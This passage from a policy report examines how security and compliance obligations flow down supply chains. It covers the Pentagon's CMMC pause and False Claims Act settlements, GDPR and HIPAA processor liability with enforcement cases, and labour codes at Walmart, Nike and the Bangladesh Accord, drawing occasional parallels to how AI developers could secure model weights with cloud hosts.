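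Estimates of the cost differ widely, probably because they measure different things. In 2021, the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. ACRA also reports the Small Business Administration's estimate of about $593,800 per certification. CSIS separates the costs of the assessment, of preparing evidence for it, and of fixing security weaknesses. A firm with poor security will spend heavily on fixes, but clause 7012 already required it to make most of them.

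The suspension did not change that clause. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, post their scores, affirm compliance every year and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). The department's own staff may also still conduct selected assessments.

Contracting officers had to remove third-party and Level 3 requirements from open solicitations as soon as practicable, and from existing contracts before the next option period or at the next scheduled administrative change, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Lawyers did not entirely agree on what the department could still require. In late July, Holland & Knight (2026) thought it could still require a third-party assessment at its discretion under the Phase 1 rules. That view is hard to reconcile with the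 order to remove such requirements.

### What the reform task force proposed

The department gave a task force 60 days to review the whole scheme, so its report was due by about 11 September. On 3 September, an acquisition memo confirmed the removal of third-party assessments and kept the self-assessments. Six days later, Davies said the department was still working through more than 1,100 responses from industry, totalling over 10,000 pages. More than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many respondents would have had to pay for assessments, so majority support for the pause isn't surprising.

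In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported the task force's short- and medium-term proposals. *CMMC Pause*, an account of that reporting by the security company Hive Systems, lists better marking of CUI, more consistent guidance for assessors and clearer explanations of which systems need protection. Slower changes included giving credit for work done under other security standards, allowing different deadlines for fixing gaps, and moving to Revision 3 of the NIST document. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form. The department had not approved these options.

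The pause was still in place on 18 November, when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, said the task force had found that clearer marking was the best way to reduce the number of firms facing these costs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That seems right. If an agency marks a whole package of documents as sensitive because one drawing is, every supplier that receives the package has to secure its systems, and so does every supplier below it.

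Primes may keep asking for certificates anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a summer survey by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments. Only 23.3% of primes said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, while 39.5% were undecided. Among subcontractors, 10.6% said their primes had paused the requirements and 76.6% had heard nothing. Redspin has a commercial interest in the result, and the percentages would fit a sample as small as 43 primes and 47 subcontractors. Still, the result makes sense, because a prime answers to the government for the work, and checking a supplier through an outside certificate costs the prime little when the supplier pays the assessor.

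An AI developer would rely on a private requirement of this kind, but it would usually have less power over its cloud host than a large defence prime contractor has over a machine shop.

### How a false statement about security becomes fraud

The False Claims Act lets the government punish contractors that lie about their security. If a contractor invoices for work under a contract that requires the NIST controls, and has knowingly hidden that it lacks important ones, the invoice can be a false claim even if the goods arrived and the price was right. The government must show that the contractor knew the claim was false, deliberately avoided the truth or recklessly disregarded it, so an honest mistake in scoring is not enough.

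The falsehood must also matter to the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays a claim in full despite actually knowing that a requirement was violated, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. A contractor could argue that the department has known about weak security for years and kept buying. In July the department insisted that the underlying duties remained in force, which should help prosecutors answer that argument, though a court would want to know what officials knew about the particular contractor.

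A contractor that loses can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A whistleblower can start the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, which gives an employee who has seen the real score a good reason to come forward.

The Act also does not require privity of contract, because it covers anyone who knowingly causes someone else to submit a false claim. A subcontractor that gives its prime a false affirmation could be liable to the government when the prime invoices the government, without the government having to sue on the subcontract.

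On 3 November 2026, the Justice Department announced that two affiliated companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million to settle such a case, after a whistleblower had filed suit. Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) calls this the largest settlement so far under the department's cybersecurity fraud programme, which began in 2021.

According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that ILC knowingly submitted false claims between January 2018 and October 2024. For much of that time, ILC allegedly lacked proper system security plans. It also allegedly failed to implement required controls, plan fixes for the gaps, or complete and submit required assessments. The government did not cite any particular attack or leak. ILC settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were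 true.

One allegation was that, from February 2023, ILC stored engineering and manufacturing documents with an outside cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the FedRAMP Moderate standard or the clause's rules on incidents. The settlement covered this allegation, and ILC paid because it had promised the government that it would choose a suitable host. An AI developer that promised a federal customer secure hosting could be in the same position.

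The case covered ILC's work under both contracts and subcontracts for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA, so being a subcontractor on some of the work did not protect the company. But ILC was also a prime contractor that had made promises directly to the government, which makes the settlement a poor guide to cases against companies that were only subcontractors. Those cases would be harder to prove, because the government would have to trace the false statement through the prime contractor's invoice.

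Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* cites smaller settlements of $4.6 million by MORSE Corp and $875,000 by Georgia Tech Research Corporation, and concludes that a false certification can create liability even without a breach.

Ramish and Prince think the suspension may increase this risk. Contractors still certify their own compliance, and without an outside assessment the government will look harder at those certifications. A contractor that has passed a third-party assessment can at least show that an independent assessor agreed with it, provided it didn't mislead that assessor.

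The False Claims Act covers an AI developer's public safety promises only if federal money is involved. A developer that overstates to the public how well it protects its model weights may break other laws, but it has not submitted a false claim for government payment. If it repeats the statement in a federal contract and bills for the work, the Act could apply.

### Does checking drive small suppliers out?

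Small firms have good reason to complain about the cost. Lattie told the subcommittee that SmartCert was quoted just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 for each of its five people, to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. Contractors can build compliance costs into their rates, as an official acknowledged in Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025), but a small firm has to spend the money before it knows whether it will win the contract, and it has fewer sales to spread the cost over.

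Some of those firms would be hard to replace. Allison Giddens, co-owner of the manufacturer Win-Tech, described suppliers that do specialised work such as heat treatment. They work from engineering drawings, and a prime can't black out the sensitive parts without removing details they need. If they leave the market, the prime may have no other supplier.

Many of the costs blamed on the assessments come from the security rules themselves. Hive Systems describes a Federal News Network investigation into internal summaries of 997 responses to the department, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and not knowing what they had to protect, and some complained about assessment fees. A firm that must buy new security software before it can pass an assessment has probably not been meeting the standard it already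 claimed to meet.

Suspending the assessment saves a compliant firm the assessor's fee and some of the work of gathering evidence. It saves a non-compliant firm much more, because it can also put off fixing its security. So the larger the savings firms report from the pause, the more the department should worry about their security. The evidence for widespread non-compliance is still limited, because the Inspector General's finding is from 2019 and fraud settlements cover only firms that were caught.

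The threat of a fraud case may not be enough to replace routine checks on small firms, which can least afford an assessment and are also the least likely to be deterred. Suppose a firm saves $300,000 by leaving out controls, and there is a 5% chance that the government finds out. If the firm cared only about money, only a penalty of more than $6 million would deter it (0.05 × $6 million = $300,000). ILC's settlement was more than twice that. But a five-person company would go bankrupt before it could pay that much, so a larger penalty would not deter it any further. It also has fewer employees who might report the missing controls.

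This favours keeping some independent checks on small suppliers while reducing the number of suppliers that need them. Accurate marking would reduce that number somewhat. Lattie and another witness, Dave Dimlich of the IT reseller SD3IT, also proposed secure online workspaces where suppliers could use sensitive information without building their own systems to store it. Giddens thought this would help, though a machine shop would still need some printed drawings on the floor.

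An AI developer could use the same approach with small vendors. A firm that tests a model or labels its outputs can often work through the developer's own systems and never hold the weights, so the developer has one less set of servers to worry about. The developer can't do this with a cloud host, which needs a usable copy of the weights to run the model. An independent assessment would be most valuable there, and a large cloud company can easily afford one.

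## Data-protection terms for processors and their subcontractors

European data-protection law requires flow-down whenever one organisation gives personal data to another firm to handle on its behalf. The firm must accept prescribed terms and put the same obligations into its own subcontracts. Regulators can also fine any firm in the chain for its own failures, regardless of the contracts' terms. US health-privacy law works similarly. Both laws bind the large cloud companies that AI developers rely on, but only for personal data, so they cover many users' prompts but generally not model weights.

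Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a controller is the body that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, and a sub-processor is a firm that the processor hires to help. If a hospital buys booking software from a company that rents servers, the hospital is the controller, the software company is the processor, and the server company is the sub-processor.

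These roles depend on what each firm does. When a business uses a model through Amazon Bedrock, the model's developer cannot see the prompts. In that case, AWS is probably the business's processor, and the developer may not be in the processing chain.

### Terms the law requires

Article 28(3) requires a binding agreement between the controller and the processor, normally a written contract. Under it, the processor must:

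- handle the data only on the controller's documented instructions
- bind its staff to confidentiality
- keep the data secure
- follow the rules on hiring sub-processors
- help the controller answer people's requests, such as a request to see or delete their data
- help the controller with security, breach reports and risk assessments
- delete or return the data when the work ends, as the controller chooses
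- give the controller the information it needs to show compliance, and allow audits

The defence department's certification clause gives a prime contractor no right to inspect its subcontractors' systems, but the GDPR gives every controller a right to audit its processors. This includes small controllers, such as a dentist who buys cloud storage for patient records.

A processor may depart from its instructions if EU or national law requires it to. Some contracts widen this exception to any "law or binding order of a governmental body". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, accepts in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) that such wording does not in itself break the rule, but warns that it does not release the processor from its other GDPR duties. An AI developer's cloud host would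 presumably want a similar exception, since no contract can override a lawful government order. The developer could at least ask the host to tell it about any such order when the law allows.

Under Article 28(4), a processor that engages a sub-processor must impose "the same data protection obligations" on it, and the sub-processor must pass them on to any sub-processor it engages. The EDPB reads "same" as the same in substance, so the wording can differ. That is more flexible than the defence department's main cybersecurity clause, which prime contractors must pass down without alteration.

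If the sub-processor fails to perform its obligations, the first processor remains fully liable to the controller. Under such a rule, Dunlop could have claimed against its wholesaler when Selfridge sold below list price.

### Adding a sub-processor

A processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it engages a sub-processor. A specific authorisation covers a named firm for a particular activity and time. If the controller does not answer a request for specific authorisation by the deadline, the EDPB treats the request as refused.

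Under a general authorisation, the controller approves a list of sub-processors at the start, and the processor can later add or replace sub-processors if it gives the controller enough notice to object. A controller that does not reply has in effect agreed, so a busy controller is much safer with specific authorisation. A processor with many customers will want general authorisation.

Processors typically put their list of subprocessors in the contract and also publish it online, where they can announce changes, according to IAPP's *Controllers, processors and subprocessors in chains*. The EDPB says the processor must actively point out each change, so updating a web page without alerting customers would not be enough.

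The EDPB also says that the controller makes the final decision on whether to engage a sub-processor. But Article 28(2) does not specify what happens after a controller objects under a general authorisation. A small software company might keep that customer's data away from the new sub-processor. A cloud company replacing a sub-processor for a whole data centre probably can't do that for one customer, who must then accept the new sub-processor or leave.

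An AI developer could use the same arrangement for firms that maintain the servers holding its model weights. Specific authorisation would suit this work better, because few firms should have such access and a mistake could be irreversible.

### How far down the chain a controller must look

In July 2024 Denmark's data-protection regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a controller must know every firm in the processing chain or only the first tier of sub-processors, and how thoroughly it must check them. The resulting opinion guides national regulators but does not bind the courts.

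The controller should have a full list of processors and their subcontractors readily available at all times, however low the risk. The list should give each firm's name, address and contact person, and describe what the firm does with the data. The processor has to supply this information and keep it up to date.

The EDPB gives several practical reasons. People can ask who has received their data, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *RW v Österreichische Post* (2023) that a controller must normally name the actual recipients. The controller may also need to react quickly to a breach several tiers down. If a firm in the middle of the chain becomes insolvent or stops answering, the controller needs to know whom to contact next.

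The controller must always verify that each processor and sub-processor offers sufficient guarantees, but the extent of the checks depends on the risk. It can send a questionnaire, read certificates and outside audit reports, or inspect the site. It may rely on its processor's information about sub-processors unless that information looks incomplete or wrong. For high-risk processing, such as some uses of medical records, it should check the information more closely. HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend* describes the board's expectations of controllers as relatively high.

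A controller does not have to collect every subcontract, but it can ask for copies, and it should when it has reason for doubt, such as a breach at a sub-processor. The processor may black out trade secrets in the copies. The EDPB also expects controllers to have a process for checking a sample of the contracts.

Sampling subcontracts is better at finding terms missing from a processor's standard template than terms missing from a few individual contracts. If the template lacks a required term, reading one copy is enough to find the gap. But if 4 of the 40 subcontracts in a chain lack the term, a random sample of 5 has a 43% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 10 has a 70% chance.

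The EDPB points out that a clause is not by itself proof that anyone has carried it out. A controller may be responsible for unlawful processing even if it chose and checked its processors properly.

### When a support firm leaks the data

Suppose a hospital uses booking software from a small company. That company rents servers from a cloud company, which hires a support firm. A technician at the support firm copies patient records to a test server with no password, and a stranger downloads them.

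| Matter | Who answers to whom | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the leak | The processors must tell the hospital without undue delay, in practice by passing the news up the chain. The hospital must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it | Article 33 |
| Compensation | The hospital answers to patients. So does any processor that broke a duty the GDPR places on processors, or went against lawful instructions | Article 82(1)–(2) |
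| Sharing the cost | Each liable firm owes a patient the full amount, and can then recover the others' shares from them | Article 82(4)–(5) |
| The hospital's contract claim | The booking company answers to the hospital for the cloud company's performance, including work the cloud company gave to the support firm | Article 28(4) and the contract |
| Claims further down | The support firm answers to the cloud company, which answers to the booking company | Article 28(4) and their contracts |
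| Fines | Each of the four answers to the regulator for its own breaches | Article 83 |

The patients have no contract with the support firm, but the statute gives them the right to sue it. Taylor Wessing's *GDPR Processor Obligations* (2020) lists this liability among the regulation's direct duties on processors, along with a duty to cooperate with regulators. Under the directive that preceded the GDPR, regulators dealt mostly with controllers.

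A firm is not liable to the patients if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The booking company might be able to prove this if it chose the cloud company carefully and put the right terms in the contract, and the regulator might also have no reason to fine it. But under Article 28(4), the booking company would still be liable to the hospital for the cloud company's failure.

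If several firms are liable, a patient can claim from the one most able to pay. GDD's *Praxistipps für die Beendigung der Auftragsverarbeitung* (2026), advice from a German data-protection association, confirms that a controller and a processor involved in the same harmful processing each owe the full amount. Suppose 50,000 patients win €100 each from the hospital, and the hospital recovers the €5 million from the booking company. If the booking company's contract with the cloud company caps the cloud company's liability at €500,000, the booking company could be left €4.5 million short.

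Once the hospital has paid the patients, it can also use Article 82(5) to claim the support firm's share directly from that firm, even though the two never signed a contract. This avoids the privity problem, but it won't help much if the support firm has no money or insurance.

The maximum fine for breaching Article 28 or the duty to keep data secure is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It doubles for breaches of the GDPR's basic principles. The regulator can fine the support firm without waiting for the cloud company to enforce its contract.

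Under the GDPR, a processor reports a data breach to the controller first, whereas a defence subcontractor reports to the government and has to give the prime contractor only a report number. The GDPR's order would suit an AI developer whose model weights were stolen, though a government might reasonably want to be told at the same time.

### Deezer's data and the processor that kept it

The music streaming service Deezer used Mobius Solutions, an Israeli marketing company, to run personalised advertising campaigns. In November 2022 Deezer told the French regulator, the CNIL, that its users' data had appeared on the dark web and that Mobius, by then its former processor, was involved.

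According to the CNIL's *Data breach* (2025), Mobius had kept a copy of the data of more than 46 million users after the contract ended. It had also used Deezer's data to improve its own services without instructions to do so. Mobius argued that three employees had copied the data without its knowledge, but the CNIL held it responsible because the copy was on one of the company's non-production systems. Mobius also argued that improving its services was part of performing the contract, but the CNIL found no term that allowed this.

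In December 2025, three years after Deezer reported the leak, the CNIL fined Mobius €1 million for failing to delete the data, acting without instructions and keeping no record of its processing. The fine was about two cents per user. The CNIL considered the company's turnover as well as the number of people affected, so the fine may have hurt Mobius more than the same amount would have hurt a large cloud company.

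Botchorichvili's *France* notes that the Mobius case confirms that the GDPR can reach processors outside the EU. Mobius had no establishment in the EU, but the CNIL had jurisdiction because it classed the analysis, segmentation and hosting of Deezer's user data as monitoring people's behaviour.

A month earlier, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled on what is apparently the same leak, in a user's claim against the streaming service. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) sets out the facts. The day before the contract ended in 2019, the processor said by email that it would delete its website and the data stored on it the next day. Instead, the data went from the live system to a test environment. The service did not get confirmation of deletion until February 2023, after the data had been offered for sale.

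The court held that the service remained responsible after the contract ended. The service had been at least slightly negligent, because the email did not cover every copy and the service never obtained written confirmation. The court sent the case back to the appeal court in Dresden, so the user had not yet won any money. DFN, the German research network, reported the case in its *Infobrief Recht 5 / 2026* (2026).

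Clyde & Co object that the German court never examined whether the processor had properly protected the data against theft. They also argue that the court was wrong to treat loss of control over data as damage in itself, because the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a possible cause of damage such as fear or annoyance. This second point greatly affects the cost of a leak, because under the German court's view every affected user has suffered damage, even without showing distress.

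On the first point, the court's reasoning seems fair to the user. Thieves can't steal data that the processor has deleted, and a request for proof in 2019 might have exposed the remaining copy. But written confirmation doesn't guarantee deletion, since the processor might have given it in good faith without knowing that its staff had hidden a copy.

An AI developer that leaves a cloud host has the same problem with its model weights. The contract should cover copies on test systems and in backups, and the developer should ask for evidence of deletion, because a host's email saying it has deleted "the model" might refer only to the copy that was serving customers.

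### Fines on processors in Britain

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined a processor under that law for the first time in March 2025, according to Pinsent Masons' *NHS processor fined £3m after ransomware data breach*. Before the GDPR, the ICO could fine only controllers.

The processor was Advanced Computer Software Group, which supplies software to the National Health Service. In August 2022 hackers entered the systems of its health and care subsidiary through a customer account that lacked multi-factor authentication, a login check beyond the password. The ICO's *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack* (2025) reports that they took information about 79,404 people, including details of how to get into the homes of 890 people receiving care there. The attack reportedly disrupted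 the NHS 111 telephone service and left some healthcare staff unable to open patient records.

The ICO found gaps in multi-factor authentication, too little vulnerability scanning and poor management of software updates. It proposed a fine of £6.09 million but settled for £3,076,320, partly because Advanced worked with the police and the NHS after the attack. Advanced agreed not to appeal.

Advanced had multi-factor authentication on many of its systems, so it could truthfully have said yes to a customer that asked whether it used it. To find the accounts without it, the customer would have had to ask which ones lacked it or test them.

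In October 2025 the ICO fined two companies in the outsourcing group Capita over a single attack in 2023, in which hackers stole the information of 6.6 million people. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) and its notes to the press, the parent had to pay £8 million as a controller and Capita Pension Solutions £6 million as a processor. Both had failed to meet the security rules, so neither could shift responsibility for the attack to the other.

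### HIPAA's rules for subcontractors

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to "covered entities", such as hospitals and health insurers, and to their "business associates", the firms that handle patient information for them. Since 2013, a subcontractor that handles this information for a business associate has also counted as a business associate. The subcontractor therefore has duties under federal law even if the firm that hired it did not give it a contract.

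HIPAA requires a contract at each tier. The hospital signs one with its software company, which signs one with its own subcontractor. According to *HHS Office for Civil Rights Settles HIPAA Investigation with Arkansas Business Associate*, these contracts generally set out the permitted uses of the information, the safeguards, and the duty to report breaches. The hospital does not need a contract with the subcontractor and, unlike the GDPR, HIPAA does not require the hospital to approve the subcontractor in advance.

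In 2023, MedEvolve, a software company in Arkansas, settled a case about a missing contract. It had left a file server open to the internet with information on 230,572 patients of two of its clients, including some Social Security numbers (Nixon Peabody, *OCR investigation of data breach results in settlement with HIPAA business associate*, 2023). At least one unauthorised person had looked at patients' information from each client.

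According to HIPAA Journal, the health department's civil rights office identified three potential violations by MedEvolve: disclosing patient information without permission, failing to assess its security risks thoroughly, and failing to sign a business associate agreement with a subcontractor. MedEvolve paid $350,000 without admitting liability. It accepted a two-year corrective plan and had to submit parts of it to the department for approval, according to Thomson Reuters' *HHS Investigation of Business Associate Results in $350,000 Settlement*.

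The department treated the missing agreement as a potential violation in its own right. In federal procurement, by contrast, a missing clause is mainly a matter between the government and its prime contractor. When a regulator can penalise the omission, a company in the middle of the chain has good reason to get its contracts signed before any data leaks.

Unlike the GDPR, HIPAA doesn't let patients sue for damages, so they have to rely on the government or find a claim under another law. But HIPAA covers cloud companies broadly. The Department of Health and Human Services considers a cloud company a business associate even if it stores only encrypted records and doesn't hold the key.

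### Audits and bargaining with cloud companies

There seem to be no good figures on how often controllers audit their processors or object to a new sub-processor. In the German case, the streaming service had no confirmation of deletion for more than three years after the contract ended, but one case is weak evidence about controllers in general. In 2024, six years after the GDPR began to apply, Denmark's regulator still had to ask how far controllers must check, so practice had probably not settled by then.

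Individual audits of a large cloud company are hard to arrange. If 10,000 customers each inspected it once a year, it would receive about 27 inspections a day. It makes more sense for one outside auditor to write a report that all the customers can read, and the EDPB accepts reports from trustworthy third parties as evidence. But the cloud company usually hires the auditor and chooses which systems to include, and the report may not address a customer's unusual concern.

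There is also little evidence on bargaining. The EDPB's opinion cites a 2022 joint inquiry by national regulators into public bodies' use of cloud services, which identified eight challenges. The EDPB had said in earlier guidelines that a small controller's weak position against a large provider does not excuse it for accepting unlawful terms. This is somewhat harsh on small controllers, because they can't rewrite the provider's standard contract and may find much the same terms elsewhere.

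Even a small controller gets a lot without bargaining, because the law requires every cloud company that handles personal data for European customers to offer audit rights, deletion and flow-down to its sub-processors. The parties negotiate the rest, such as how much notice the customer gets of a new sub-processor, who pays for an audit and how far the provider can cap its liability.

The GDPR doesn't oblige a host to take on a frontier AI developer's voluntary promise about model weights or dangerous capabilities, so the developer has to bargain for the basic terms as well. But it may be one of the host's largest customers, so unlike the dentist, it can reasonably ask for its own inspection or for a say in what the outside auditor examines.

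## Voluntary supplier codes: Walmart, Nike and the Bangladesh Accord

Retailers and clothing brands often impose labour standards on their suppliers without any legal duty to. They do this through supplier codes, which are rules on matters such as pay, hours and safety that a factory must accept to get orders. Walmart and Nike both wrote codes in 1992. American judges held that factory workers had no claim against Walmart when its suppliers broke its code, and years of audits at Nike's suppliers had mixed results. In the Bangladesh Accord of 2013, brands instead made binding promises to trade unions, and the unions later took two brands to arbitration.

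### Doe v. Wal-Mart

Walmart made its code, "Standards for Suppliers", part of its supply contracts. Suppliers had to follow local law and local industry standards on pay, hours, forced labour, child labour and discrimination. Under the heading "Right of Inspection", Walmart stated that it or a firm it chose "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection". If a supplier broke the rules or refused an inspection, Walmart could cancel its orders and stop doing business with that supplier.

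Kenny recounts in *Code or Contract* that workers at suppliers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued Walmart in Los Angeles in September 2005. The case ended in 2009, when the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Doe v. Wal-Mart*. The workers alleged that only 8% of audits in 2004 were unannounced, that workers were often coached on what to tell auditors, and that inspectors were pressured to write positive reports about factories that broke Walmart's supplier code. They also alleged that Walmart's low prices and short deadlines forced suppliers to break the code. There was no trial, so these allegations were never tested. The judges assumed they were true and asked whether the workers would then have a claim.

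The workers' main argument was that they could enforce the supply contracts as third-party beneficiaries. They read "will undertake" as Walmart's promise to its suppliers to monitor the factories for the workers' benefit. The court held that Walmart had reserved a right to inspect without accepting a duty to do so. It reasoned that the heading described inspection as a right, and that the code set out penalties for a supplier that broke the rules but none for Walmart if it never inspected.

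The workers also relied on the suppliers' promises to treat them properly. But the suppliers had made those promises to Walmart, and an outsider who benefits from a promise of this kind can sue only the party that made it. By that reasoning, a worker might have had a claim against the supplier, but the court did not have to decide that question.

The negligence claims failed for much the same reason. Negligence requires a duty of care, and the Ninth Circuit found that Walmart had never undertaken to protect the workers. Any inspections it made were voluntary and did not create a duty. Walmart was not the workers' joint employer either, because setting prices, deadlines and quality standards did not give it daily control over their work. A fourth claim, that Walmart had unjustly profited from the workers' mistreatment, failed because its connection with the workers was too remote.

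The ruling on negligence has a decent practical justification: if inspecting a factory made the buyer liable for what happened there, a cautious buyer would stop inspecting. The ruling on the contract is more debatable, because "will undertake" is how people usually word a promise. Adams Drafting's *Wal-Mart Case Raises Issue of Categories of Contract Language* treats the case as a question of drafting. The workers would have had little to argue about if the clause had stated that Walmart "may inspect", and a strong claim if it had stated that Walmart "must inspect every factory once a year, and workers may enforce this duty". But neither Walmart nor its suppliers had any reason to propose the second version.

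### Whether Nike's audits improved conditions

Other companies make almost everything Nike sells. In the mid-2000s its suppliers had more than 800 factories in 51 countries and over 600,000 workers, while Nike employed about 24,000 people. Nike at first refused any responsibility for conditions in those factories, then wrote a code that every supplier had to sign and display. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) used Nike's own records to find out whether checking compliance with the code improved conditions.

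The first of the two main measures was an in-depth audit that Nike's compliance staff introduced in 2002. It took about 48 hours, covered more than 80 items, such as pay and hiring, and gave the factory a score out of 100. Nike announced these audits in advance. The second was a grade from A to D, which the local compliance manager gave each factory after considering all its audits and visits.

Conditions seemed to improve, judging by the audit scores. The 575 factories in the data averaged 65 on their first in-depth audit, and the 117 that Nike audited again rose from an average of 64 to 70. The grades were much less encouraging. Of the 763 factories with more than one grade, 36% had a lower grade at the end than at the start, 42% had the same grade, and only 22% had a higher one.

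Locke and colleagues suggest that the in-depth audit relied more on documents and that suppliers may have learned to prepare paperwork and coach workers. Local managers, who knew what happened on the factory floor, were harder to fool. Nike's compliance managers gave similar explanations in interviews.

The falling grades don't prove that conditions got worse, though. If A counts as 4 and D as 1, the average grade was about 2.95 in 2002, 2.55 in 2003 and 2.58 in 2004. Conditions in hundreds of factories probably didn't deteriorate that much in a single year and then stop. The drop came just after Nike introduced the tougher audit, so Nike's managers may have found problems they had missed before. The mix of factories also changed from year to year. At most, the records show that several years of monitoring did not produce a clear improvement.

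### What the better factories had in common

Factories in countries with stronger legal institutions scored higher on their first in-depth audit, and smaller factories did better than large ones. Foreign ownership made no clear difference.

Factories also scored about half a point higher, out of 100, for each extra visit from Nike's staff. The association still held when Locke and colleagues left out visits by compliance staff. Many of the other visitors were production and quality specialists who helped factories plan their work better. A factory that plans well needs less last-minute overtime, and one that has spent money on training its workers has a reason to keep them. The data are also consistent with the opposite explanation, that Nike's specialists preferred to spend time at well-run factories.

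A factory that made only Nike goods would be expected to score between 4 and 9 points lower than a similar one that made almost none, even though it depended more on Nike. The estimate varies with whether the calculation allows for region. Locke and colleagues suggest that several brands buying from the same factory may reinforce each other's demands. But their codes can also conflict, and some suppliers had to move their fire extinguishers depending on which brand's auditor was coming.

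Audit scores can miss major differences in working conditions. Two unionised Mexican factories that made T-shirts for Nike received very similar scores, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Improving Work Conditions in a Global Supply Chain*. But one paid its workers more and gave bonuses for teamwork, while the other based bonuses on individual output. *Beyond Corporate Codes of Conduct* (Locke and Romis, 2006) attributes the differences in conditions to how each factory organised its work and managed its staff.

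Nike later provided a better test of whether practical help improves working conditions. It trained clothing suppliers in lean manufacturing, a system that cuts waste and stocks of unfinished goods and gives workers more responsibility for quality. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke, 2017) followed more than 300 factories in 11 developing countries from 2009 to 2013, comparing changes in those that adopted the system with changes over the same period in those that had not. Adoption was associated with a fall of 15 percentage points in failing labour grades, which mainly reflected pay and working hours.

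This is stronger evidence than the earlier study, because the result can't be explained by some factories having always been well run. Distelhorst and colleagues also checked that the adopters were not already improving faster and that closer monitoring by Nike did not explain the difference. But they found no clear effect on health and safety, and factories in China did not improve at all. Lean manufacturing may have helped with pay and hours because it gives managers a reason to keep trained workers, but it gives them much less reason to make safety improvements such as installing a second fire escape.

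Critics of supplier codes argue that companies use them to protect their reputations and limit legal liability, and that private audits displace governments and unions. Defenders reply that many governments cannot enforce their labour laws and private audits can support public inspectors. Nike's records suggest that codes are a poor substitute for a working legal system, since suppliers under the same code did better where the law was stronger, but the records don't show that the codes weakened governments.

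### What makes auditors report fewer violations

In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard prohibited, trapped some of the workers.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites this fire as a reason to study the auditors themselves. It analyses nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers by one large auditing firm, which recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The study compares different audits of the same supplier, so differences in quality between factories could not explain the results.

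| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the supplier before | 0.3 fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | Nearly 0.5 more |
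| The audit was unannounced | 0.2 more, but possibly by chance |

The first two effects compound, so a supplier that paid for its own audit and got a familiar auditor would have about 12% fewer violations on its report (0.92 × 0.96 ≈ 0.88). The difference is modest, but a buyer can avoid it cheaply by paying for the audit and sending a new auditor. Managers at auditing firms told Short and colleagues that sending the same people back can make an audit quicker and cheaper, so a buyer that wants new auditors may have to insist on them.

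The result for unannounced audits is surprising, given how much the Walmart workers emphasized advance notice. Perhaps surprise visits mostly catch problems that are easy to hide, such as child workers whom a manager can send home for the day. A simple count of violations understates the importance of these problems, because it gives a locked fire exit the same weight as a missing workplace notice.

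Short and colleagues also found that each successive audit of a supplier recorded fewer violations. The second recorded nearly one fewer than the first, and the third about 1.3 fewer than the second. Suppliers may have fixed the problems or become better at hiding them. An auditor's report alone can't show which, and there were signs of both at Nike.

### The Bangladesh Accord

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed and killed about 1,100 factory workers. Brands then came under intense pressure to do more than send auditors, and they signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions, counts about 200 brands and retailers from more than 20 countries and over 1,600 supplier factories in the Accord.

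The Accord provided for independent safety inspections. Each brand had to require its suppliers to make repairs by mandatory deadlines, and had to stop buying from factories that failed to comply. Brands owed this flow-down duty to the unions, which could take a brand that did nothing to arbitration. Because the unions were parties to the agreement, they did not have to persuade a judge that it was meant to benefit outsiders. In the Walmart case, no contracting party represented the workers.

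Each brand also had to negotiate commercial terms that made it financially feasible for suppliers to pay for the repairs, as IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* explains. This requirement addressed the Walmart workers' complaint about low prices, since a factory may be unable to afford a new fire escape if the buyer demanding it also cuts the price of each shirt. Under the Accord, the brand could not simply threaten to move its orders and leave the factory to find the money.

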